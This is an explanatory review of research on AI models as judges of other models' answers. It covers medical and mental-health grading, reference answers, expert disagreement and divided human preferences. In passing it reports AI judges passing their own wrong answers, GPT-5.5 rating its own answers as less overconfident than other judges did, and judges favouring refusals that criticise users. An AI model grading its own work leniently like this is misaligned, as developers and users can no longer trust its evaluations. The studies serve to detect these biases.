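In medicine, the safe response to an incomplete question is often to say what is missing. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether models do this by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from the medical test HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the shortened conversations. The same four models then judged every answer only on whether it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, instead of answering as if nothing were missing.

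Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the 200 answers without seeing the models' names or verdicts. The stricter clinician approved 52% of them and the other approved 70%. The AI judges approved 66% (Grok), 72% (Gemini), 80% (Claude) and 84% (GPT-5.5). All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, and they mostly erred by approving answers that clinician rejected. GPT-5.5, for example, approved 17 answers that the stricter clinician rejected and rejected only one that the clinician approved. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient, and Grok was slightly stricter.

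The clinicians gave the same verdict on 74% of the answers, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.47. Their approval rates differed by 18 points, which is as large as some of the gaps between clinicians and AI judges. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI judges were more lenient than one careful doctor, but weaker evidence that they were more lenient than doctors in general.

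Even when all four AI judges approved an answer, the stricter clinician rejected it about a quarter of the time. Requiring four approvals rather than at least two to count an answer as safe raised chance-corrected agreement with that clinician from 0.30 to 0.56, but raised agreement with the more lenient clinician only from 0.35 to 0.38. The right threshold for an AI panel depends on which clinician the developer wants to match, though these differences are uncertain with only 50 answers.

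The choice of judge also affected how safe each model looked. When GPT-5.5 judged its own answers, it rated 14% of them overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30%. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. Afrasyab estimates that about 11 percentage points remain after adjusting for this leniency, though that estimate is not statistically significant on its own.

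The 50 answers that the clinicians judged came from 33 shortened prompts, many of them flawed. Of these prompts, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, 14 could still be answered properly, and others asked for rewriting or administrative work, where medical uncertainty was irrelevant. The AI judges were still more lenient than the human majority without the flawed cases. On 28 answers to clinical questions that had really lost relevant information, the gap grew from 21 to 29 percentage points. However, Afrasyab decided which prompts were flawed and was also the third human rater, so an independent team would need to repeat the check.

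### Clinicians and people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the largest published effort to bring clinicians into this kind of judgment. It covers conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide and self-harm, and conversations in which a user has become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians took part, drawn from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of models' replies and advised on the approach. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's definitions and policies. OpenAI does not say whether it used the clinicians' ratings as preference labels in training, so their documented role is closer to setting and checking the standard.

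Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 and earlier models. Automatic graders separately scored over 1,000 conversations of each kind.

| Type of conversation | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | Automatic graders: compliant replies, August to October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% to 92% |
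| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% |

Both columns show improvement, but each compares the new model with a different old one, so they can't be used to check the automatic graders against the clinicians. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company also deliberately built the new mental-health and emotional-reliance tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary use.

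The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, about the same rate as InstructGPT's contractors on ordinary answers, even though the clinicians were specialists judging a narrower question. OpenAI gives only the raw percentages, which include agreement by chance. If clinicians had approved half the replies, agreement corrected for chance would be between 0.42 and 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had approved 80%, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28. Labels in this area therefore need several clinicians per reply, and an AI judge that disagrees with one clinician a quarter of the time may do no worse than a second clinician would.

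Warning signs may also appear outside the exchange being judged. In later work on risks that become clear only over time, OpenAI describes signals that can be subtle, spread over several messages or hidden in an otherwise ordinary conversation. A labeller, whether a clinician or a model, could miss them if shown only the last message and two possible replies.

### One conversation judged three ways

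In an example from Mu and colleagues, a user asks how to end their life. None of the three models gives the information, so the replies differ only in how they respond to the person. The verdicts below come from OpenAI's 2024 rules.

| Reply, in outline | Recommends professional help | Gives a phone number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges a difficult time, urges the user to seek help and gives a US lifeline | Yes | Yes | Less good |
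| Expresses sympathy and tells the user to reach out to someone | No | No | Less good |
| Expresses sympathy, says people care, mentions mental health professionals and declines the request | Yes | No | Ideal |

An AI judge using the psychological-harm scale from *Chain of Risk* would probably give all three replies a score of 1, which means supportive and safe, or close to it. Higher scores are for replies that are dismissive, manipulative or encourage harm. The scale could therefore screen out a dangerous reply, but it would give a reward model little guidance about which of these three is best. It also conflicts with the 2024 rules on the phone number, because its example of a safe reply to a sad user includes a helpline. A US number doesn't help a user in another country, but leaving out every number means that some users who could have called one don't get it. OpenAI's 2025 article includes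 a sample reply to a frightened user that avoids the problem by offering the US crisis number only "if you're in the U.S."

OpenAI's researchers judged these replies in 2024 and no clinician did, so the clinicians' views here are hypothetical. One clinician might mark down all three replies for not first asking whether the user is in immediate danger. The same clinician might worry that the "ideal" reply, which ends by saying it cannot help with the request, would discourage the user from writing again. Another might prefer a short reply that quickly directs the user to human help, and see further questions from a chatbot as a delay. By OpenAI's figures, two clinicians would disagree on about one reply in four.

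If the clinicians decided that a reply should ask about immediate danger, that requirement could become another yes-or-no proposition, and an AI judge could check thousands of replies for it. But the 2024 rules, which Mu and colleagues offered only as an example policy, list asking the user for information as undesirable in these conversations. A judge that applied those rules perfectly would have lowered the score of every reply that asked about immediate danger.

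## Rare cases and answers the judge cannot check itself

People often use the term "edge case" for items that a judge or its rules handle badly. The term covers several different problems, and rarity is only one of them, though it is the reason usually given for assigning edge cases to human labellers.

### Three kinds of edge case

Some items are unfamiliar to the judge because they differ from its training data. For example, everyone who grew up in a region may know the answer to a riddle told mainly there, but a judge trained on few riddles in that language may reject a good answer because that answer was not in its training data.

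In other items, two written rules conflict. Suppose a rubric requires a reply to list every known interaction between a patient's medicines and also to stay under 100 words. If the patient takes nine medicines, there are 36 pairs, and probably no reply can satisfy both criteria. The judge then has to decide which criterion matters more, unless somebody has already written that down.

The judge also cannot work out the correct answer to some items. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-year telephone lease. Abigail pays $3,000 on 1 April and owes two later instalments of $9,000 each, and the task is to work out how the lease affects her accounts for the year to 31 December. The correct expense is $7,875, nine months' share of the $21,000 total. A judge that can't do the calculation has little reason to reject a tidy answer that records only the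 $3,000 she has paid.

A developer who sent only rare items to people would miss many of the items that an AI judge gets wrong, because common items can also be hard to judge. Questions about leases can be hard for an AI judge, for example, even though leases are everyday work for an accountant. Some rare items are easy to judge, such as a question about an obscure village when the prompt contains the answer.

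### How judges settle conflicting criteria

Two judges can see the same strengths in a pair of answers and still choose different winners. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 AI judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. In some cases, two judges had clear views on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. They still chose different overall winners in 14.5% of those cases.

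These attributes are not a developer's written rules, but a rubric that lists criteria without ranking them creates the same difficulty, because the judge then weighs the criteria by its own priorities. The researchers estimate that Gemma-4-31B weights following instructions above correctness, and that Gemma-3-27B weights empathy above correctness.

People can fix this without labelling every such item. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on the attributes and learned new weights from existing labels. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66% to 72%. Without one unusually predictable dataset, the gain was about 4 points. In a smaller experiment on three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels, so a few hundred may be enough to teach a judge which criterion should prevail.

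However, new weights cannot correct a judge that is wrong about the facts, and the judges disagreed most about factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed about harmfulness in 91.5% of comparisons but about factual accuracy in only 64.2%. Guessing would be expected to produce 50% agreement.

### Whether judging is easier than answering

Judging an answer looks easier than writing one. A reader who could not have written a proof may still find the flaw in it, and a judge who guesses between two answers will be right half the time.

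In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions with known answers, taken from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and coding contests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it got right sometimes but not always. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. Because the same model wrote both, their style gives the judge little help in telling which is correct. The judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it favoured the correct answer without contradicting itself.

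| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| o1-preview | 66% | 80% | 86% | 86% | 75% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63% | 69% | 84% | 83% | 71% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 81% |

With a plainer prompt, GPT-4o scored 51%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. That description is a little harsh, since a judge that guessed at random each time it saw a pair would be right in both orders only 25% of the time.

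The last three rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Giving o3-mini more time raised its reasoning score from 69% to 90%, but its knowledge score only from 63% to 68%. Thinking longer helps a judge work out an answer, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The models in the table are now old, and current frontier models would probably score higher.

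Tan and colleagues also asked four models to answer the questions themselves. GPT-4o answered 55% of the questions correctly and judged 57% of the pairs correctly. The figures were 65% and 64% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 58% and 57% for Llama 3.1 405B, and 40% and 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Overall, judging was about as hard as answering. All four models judged better than they answered in mathematics but worse in coding, where Claude wrote correct programs for 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. This weakness matters less for training, because a developer can often run the programs against tests.

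The test may make judging look harder than it is. A judge had to be right with the two answers shown in both orders, while a model answering the question needed to be right only once. The judge was also instructed to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given, which ties its judgment to its ability to answer. The result is therefore better evidence that the two abilities rise together than that judging and answering are equally difficult.

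When the researchers built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead of GPT-4o's, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45%, while GPT-4o scored 54% on the new pairs. Claude was worst at judging the questions that it answered unreliably itself. A developer who uses a model to label its own answers during training will have the same problem, because those answers contain the mistakes that the model is least likely to notice.

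### Polished answers that miss the instruction

A judge can also be wrong about a pair that any careful reader could settle. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of such pairs, LLMBar. For many pairs, the preferred answer was a weak model's response to the instruction, and the rejected answer was a stronger writer's response to a similar but different instruction. If the instruction was to list the ingredients of a dish, for example, the rejected answer might be an excellent guide to cooking it. Experts agreed on the better answer 94% of the time.

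GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of 100 ordinary pairs but on only 73% of 319 pairs designed to mislead it. Adding general rules to the prompt, such as prioritizing answers that follow the instruction faithfully, raised its accuracy on the misleading pairs to 81%. When GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and answer before judging, it reached 83%. Some weaker judges, including ChatGPT, did worse than chance on the misleading pairs. ChatGPT scored low partly because the researchers had kept the pairs that ChatGPT judges tended to get wrong.

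*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open-source judges on LLMBar. Showing them a reference answer raised their average agreement with one another from 77% to 81% across five sets of pairs, but only from 76% to 78% on LLMBar's misleading pairs. Judges can agree and still be wrong, but the small gain suggests that a good reference may not stop them from being distracted by polish.

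*RewardBench 2* tests instruction-following and other skills with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are previously unreleased requests from real chatbot users. In most areas the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Another area covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks whether a reward model scores all the right answers above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The table gives results from 2025 for one reward model and two AI judges.

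| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Average of all six areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 76.5% |

All three scored lowest on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A program can check constraints like this exactly, so the low scores are a reason to use a program rather than a person. The factuality scores need more caution because two language models decided which answers were accurate. The researchers kept the answers on which both models agreed and spot-checked some of them. If both models made the same factual error, a judge that made it too would be marked correct.

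The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested in 2026 were right on 91% to 93% of pairs from this benchmark, but picking the right answer out of four is harder because a judge has to prefer it to three wrong ones. A judge that got each of those comparisons right 92% of the time, independently, would get all three right 78% of the time.

### Marking questions the judge cannot answer

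*No Free Labels* directly tested whether a judge can mark answers to a question it would get wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions like the one about the telephone lease, each with a full reference answer, and spent about an hour on each pair. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer, counting it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

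Five of the six models then acted as judges. People had already marked these models' answers, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. The judges worked with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written one. The table shows chance-corrected agreement with the annotators when three of the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer.

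| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

On questions it could not answer, Phi 4 judged no better than chance without a human reference. Using its own answer as a reference made GPT-4o worse on such questions, because it was marking against a wrong answer. A human reference removed most of the gap for both. Marking one answer at a time was harder for the judges, but the reference helped there too. On questions GPT-4o had failed, it raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.16 to 0.81. A small judge with a human reference could do better than GPT-4o without one.

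The judges also favoured themselves, passing their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, especially without a human reference.

A person doesn't have to write the reference, as long as it is correct. The researchers compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across all five judges, agreement with the annotators was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with human references that the researchers had made wrong. A wrong reference can therefore be worse than none, although the judges occasionally detected the error and overrode the reference.

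Experts can save time by checking AI-written references instead of writing their own, but the check is necessary. Researchers who reviewed the 40 references GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

A reference answer, like a rubric, can help an AI judge grade every answer the model gives to a question, so an hour of expert work could support many labels.

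GPT-4o and the other judges in this study are now old. The frontier models of 2026 can presumably answer many more of the questions, so they need a reference answer less often. But they may still be unable to grade answers to the questions they get wrong, and as models improve, developers need harder questions to train them. People may not grade those answers correctly either, since they also struggle to check the work of strong models.

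According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a reference can also miss correct answers that are less specific than it is, or that cover only part of a question with many answers. If the reference gives Versailles as the place where diplomats signed a treaty, a judge may reject "France", even though the question asked only for the country. Averaging several judges does not help when they all rely on the same incomplete reference.

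### Dietitians, psychologists and lawyers

In some expert fields, there may be no single correct answer. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare two answers to each of 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

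| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 75% | 72% |
| Between experts and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Between experts and GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |

After correction for 50% chance agreement, the experts' agreement with one another was 0.50 and 0.44 in the two fields, while their agreement with the ordinary judge was only 0.28 and 0.20. But the study is small. Each field had 25 questions, so a single question shifts raw agreement by 4 percentage points, equal to the whole gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert.

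The experts' explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian said an answer for someone with diabetes should warn about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts preferred short answers that would not overwhelm a client.

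Szymanski and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had learned this taste from lay people, whose preferences developers commonly use in training. In a follow-up, lay users agreed significantly more with the ordinary judge than with the one told to act as an expert. If the explanation is right, some of the AI judge's failings in these fields came from human labels.

Newer models have had similar trouble with law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tests models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. A language model's grades for the exam differed substantially from the examiners'. This fits the pattern in *No Free Labels* if the grader knew the law no better than the models that took the exam.

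### Criteria written by experts

In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, doctors write criteria for each conversation, and an AI grader checks answers against them. If a criterion requires the answer to tell the user to seek emergency care, the grader only has to check whether the answer gives that advice, not whether the symptoms call for it. The doctors' criteria serve much the same purpose as the accountants' reference answers.

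Some criteria still require clinical judgment, such as whether an answer expresses suitable uncertainty. Afrasyab's two clinicians often disagreed on such criteria, and the AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. A developer should therefore check whether a grader's mistakes are too lenient or too strict, as well as how many it makes.

*ProfBench* applies the approach outside medicine. Experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting gave more than 7,000 verdicts on whether answers met specific criteria. Developers can compare an AI grader's verdicts with the experts' on each criterion to see where the grader fails, which an overall preference for one report over another would not show.

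### Errors that newer judges still share

JudgeBench scores rose from GPT-4o to o3-mini, which suggests that reasoning models are much better at judging problems they can solve themselves. Results on less familiar material are mixed. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used AI judges to mark models' answers to riddles from many communities. The judges' chance-corrected agreement with human annotators on whether an answer was correct was about 0.8, close to the annotators' agreement with one another. Unfamiliar content alone is therefore not enough reason to send an item to a person.

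But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and they were more likely to err on answers that were valid but different from the expected one. Individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of these answers, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. For example, the usual answer to a riddle about what gets wetter as it dries is "a towel", but "a sponge" is also defensible. A reward based on such a judge would teach a model to avoid unusual answers even when they are right. The exact rates are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about which answers were "different but valid".

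The judges were also too lenient with the strongest models. Of the answers that people rejected, the judges jointly accepted 9.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 6.9% of GPT-5.5's. If wrong answers become more convincing as models improve, a judge that was accurate early in training may pass more errors later.

JudgeBench, LLMBar and *No Free Labels* all give the judge a question and one or two answers. An agent that spends hours on a software or research project leaves a much longer record, and the judge may have to notice that a late conclusion depends on an early result nobody checked. A high score on JudgeBench is weak evidence that a model can do this. References will probably also help less with such work, because an agent can reach a good result by many routes and a reference usually describes only one.

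## Judgments on which people reasonably disagree

An accountant can show that $7,875 is the right expense for the telephone lease, so a labeller who preferred the answer with $3,000 made a mistake. But nobody can show that a nervous presenter ought to want sympathy instead of brisk advice. A labeller who picks the brisk reply may have read both carefully and want something different from what most people want.

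Developers should treat dissenting labels differently depending on whether they reflect error or taste. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 60 prefer the first. If one answer is correct and people err independently, the majority in a group this large is almost certainly right, and the developer should discard the other 40 labels. If the split reflects taste, those 40 labels accurately record what 40 people want, and discarding them loses that information.

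A developer can't tell from a vote count whether labellers disagree because of mistakes or taste. The developer can ask them for their reasons, or show them the same pair again a week later, since mistakes tend to change on a second reading and tastes mostly don't. Discussion also helps. It settled most disagreements between researchers in the 2020 summary experiment, so many of these must have come from something one of them had missed or misunderstood.

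### What a single winner leaves out

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to the panicking presenter, and 60 prefer the warm one while 40 prefer the brisk one. If a developer records only the majority's choice, the entry is the same as if all 100 had preferred the warm reply. Training on that entry keeps pushing the two replies' scores apart, as with the all-or-nothing labels that Anthropic avoided, whereas training on all 100 labels leads to a gap of only 0.41.

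The size of the gap affects how often users see each reply. Suppose a starting model writes only these two replies, equally often, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1. By the formula behind DPO, the trained model then writes the warm reply 60% of the time with a gap of 0.41 and 95% of the time with a gap of 3. Keeping the split in the labels does not always preserve it in the model's replies. With β at 0.1, even a gap of 0.41 makes the model write the warm reply 98% of the time.

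Recording only the winner also leaves out who the 40 people are. If most of them are experienced speakers who want a checklist, a model could first ask users how experienced they are and then give nearly everyone an answer that suits them.

Most labelling projects use too few people per pair to measure how divided people are. If 40% of a population preferred the brisker of two replies, three labellers drawn at random would all agree only 28% of the time, and a majority of them would choose the brisk reply 35% of the time.

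### Why labellers disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels from two datasets that had previously offered only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as divided if labellers disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Labellers strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

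The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to work out the causes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes the better gift |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Numbered points or headings in a comparison of two hot pots |
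| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Told to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | A false claim about an algorithm |

Refusals were another source of disagreement, mainly in MultiPref, where a fifth of the divided pairs compared two ways of refusing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preference, rather than labelling error, explains most disagreement. Their figures support that, but errors contributed to up to a quarter of the divided pairs. The researchers also relied on their own interpretation to identify causes, and when three of them classified the same pairs separately, their chance-corrected agreement was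 just under 0.6. A labeller who skimmed the long answer would also leave the same record as one who prefers short answers.

NVIDIA left pairs with high annotator disagreement out of the original HelpSteer2 release and later filtered HelpSteer3 in a similar way. Such filtering makes sense when the disagreement comes from errors, but on matters of taste it removes the evidence that people differ.

### How reward models and AI judges handle divided pairs

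Ideally, a reward model would give two answers very different scores when people agree on which is better and similar scores when they don't. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then tested whether the gap in scores could distinguish a pair of answers on which people strongly disagreed from a pair on which they agreed. Random guessing would be right half the time. Models trained on majority labels were right 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, and models trained on every individual label were right 44% and 49% of the time. Two larger published reward models also did no better than chance.

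Reward models that predict a spread of opinion were more successful. One version gives each answer an average score and a variance, with a high variance indicating that some people like the answer and others dislike it. It identified the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which answer people preferred as well as an ordinary reward model did. Another version, which predicts how many labellers would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2 but still got about one comparison in three wrong.

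AI judges were no better at recognising when labellers disagreed. With a standard judging prompt that allowed ties, a judge named a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which labellers agreed and 74% of those on which they disagreed. Where labellers had strongly preferred opposite answers, it named a winner 76% of the time.

When labellers were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it chose one that urged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time, but one that clearly stated it could not comply only 22% of the time. It also preferred refusals that criticised the user's request or values 65% of the time, although OpenAI's 2024 safety rules treat such criticism as a fault.

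Similar preferences affect how developers compare finished models. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that an AI judge scores. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always scored compliance higher. On six ambiguous requests, one model asked the user to clarify and lost five times.

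A developer who trains on an AI judge's labels adopts the judge's preferences on questions that divide people, such as a preference for compliance or for answering without asking questions first. These preferences may be defensible, but the developer may never have decided to adopt them.

### Differences between groups

If opinions differ by age, ethnicity or nationality, the choice of labellers affects the result even when every labeller is careful. To study this, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 104 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. With that many raters, the margin of sampling error on a 60–40 split is about ten points either way. With the usual three to five raters, the margin would be far too large to detect the split.

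Which group of raters agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. White raters gave the same answer as others in their group most often, and multiracial raters did so least often, but Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability. These results cover only agreement within each group, so they do not show whether one group found a conversation safe that another found unsafe. The groups were also small, with 13 to 25 people each.

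The dataset shows how hard it is to separate sincere disagreement from poor work. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for low quality, including some who worked suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label. The second rule removes people who aren't reading, but it would also remove someone who read all 350 conversations and honestly found none of them unsafe.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models. The participants rated the replies on a scale from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden from them. The researchers steered many of the conversations towards personal values and controversial subjects, and gave participants no guidelines on what made a reply good.

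In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, rating their importance between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. So people disagree about how much a model's values should matter, as well as which values it should have.

What people said they wanted in the survey also correlated only weakly with how they rated the same qualities in actual conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular models, conversations or task design may explain this. Whatever the reason, a constitution that developers write from survey answers may not produce the replies people prefer once they see them.

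### AI judges in eight Indian languages

An AI judge might still stand in for people on questions that divide them if it could reproduce their typical opinion. The Microsoft Research study *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil and Telugu. Three people had independently scored each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life. The same answers were then scored by five AI judges: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

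The raters judged answers on three criteria: task quality (whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can check), linguistic acceptability (whether it sounds grammatical and natural to a native speaker), and hallucinations (whether it contains unsupported content). The table gives correlations between pairs of raters, where 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that the scores are unrelated.

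| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another almost exactly as much as people did. But they were agreeing partly on something other than what people valued, so their level of agreement doesn't show that they were as good as a human panel.

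Some health questions illustrate how AI judges and people can value different things in an answer. One user, writing in Kannada, asks how to complain about a local health centre that demands money for treatment. AI judges valued full instructions for filing a complaint, whereas people wanted the answer to recognise that the user depends on the same centre and may fear retaliation. Another user's daughter has cut her forehead. The AI judges favoured sending her to a plastic surgeon, while people also cared about which doctor the family could reach and afford. Mukherjee and colleagues picked these cases by hand and present them only as illustrations.

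### Comparing a judge with people on equal terms

A common way to test an AI judge is to correlate its scores with the average of several people's scores. This makes the judge look better than comparing it with one person would, because averaging partly cancels individual errors and quirks. On task quality, the judges' correlation with one person at a time was 0.42, lower than the 0.47 between two people. Their correlation with the average of all three raters was 0.52, and comparing that figure with 0.47 would make the judges seem better than people at predicting human opinion.

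The percentages in the table avoid this problem because every comparison is between two individual raters. Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a second matched comparison, in which they averaged the ratings of two of the three people and measured how well the judge and the third person each matched that same average. They repeated this with each person in turn as the third. On task quality, one judge did slightly better than the average person, but no judge did so on the other two criteria.

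The same method shows how much a panel of judges can add. The study reports its results as angles, which the table converts into approximate correlations with the average of two people.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges averaged | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
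| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Averaging five AI judges closed most of the gap with a single person on the two subjective criteria, but each added judge helped less. Extrapolating to more judges suggests that even a very large panel would fall just short of one person. Averaging does not remove the errors the judges share, as in Kohli's panel. On hallucinations the remaining gap is tiny, and it is extrapolated from only five judges. But the comparison favours the panel, because it sets the average of many judges against one person. The average of five people would be a harder standard.

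Even the best weighting of the judges left about 80% of the variation in average human scores unexplained on the subjective criteria, and 55% on task quality. A perfect judge of shared opinion would also leave some variation unexplained, because an average of three people's scores still reflects individual quirks. If those quirks are independent, they account for about 37% of the variation on the subjective criteria and 27% on task quality. The judges therefore missed a good deal of what people had in common, especially on the subjective criteria.

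### Why training on human scores did not help more

Mukherjee and colleagues further trained three open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, on a separate set of health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They used 5,683 human scores and, for some models, also 2,935 human preferences between answers. None of the training questions appeared in the test.

Before training, the models' scores were only a third as spread out as human scores. Training widened the spread to match, but the average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, because the models mostly spread their scores further apart in the same order or reordered the answers in ways unrelated to human opinion. At most 3.5% of the change in scores, measured as squared distance, moved them towards the human ranking. On the completeness criterion, agreement with people got worse.

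Including human-scored examples in the prompt worked about as well as training. With up to three examples, Sarvam-M improved from 0.11 to 0.18, and no trained version did better overall. GPT-5.5 without examples reached 0.12. But in Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, adding examples to a long prompt lowered agreement with people, so the benefit may depend on how well the judge already predicts what the raters value.

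These results show that ordinary training helped little on the health data, but not how large a gap to human agreement remained. The data do not identify individual raters, and nobody can calculate how well the raters agreed with one another, so a correlation of 0.18 might be far below the human level or fairly close to it.

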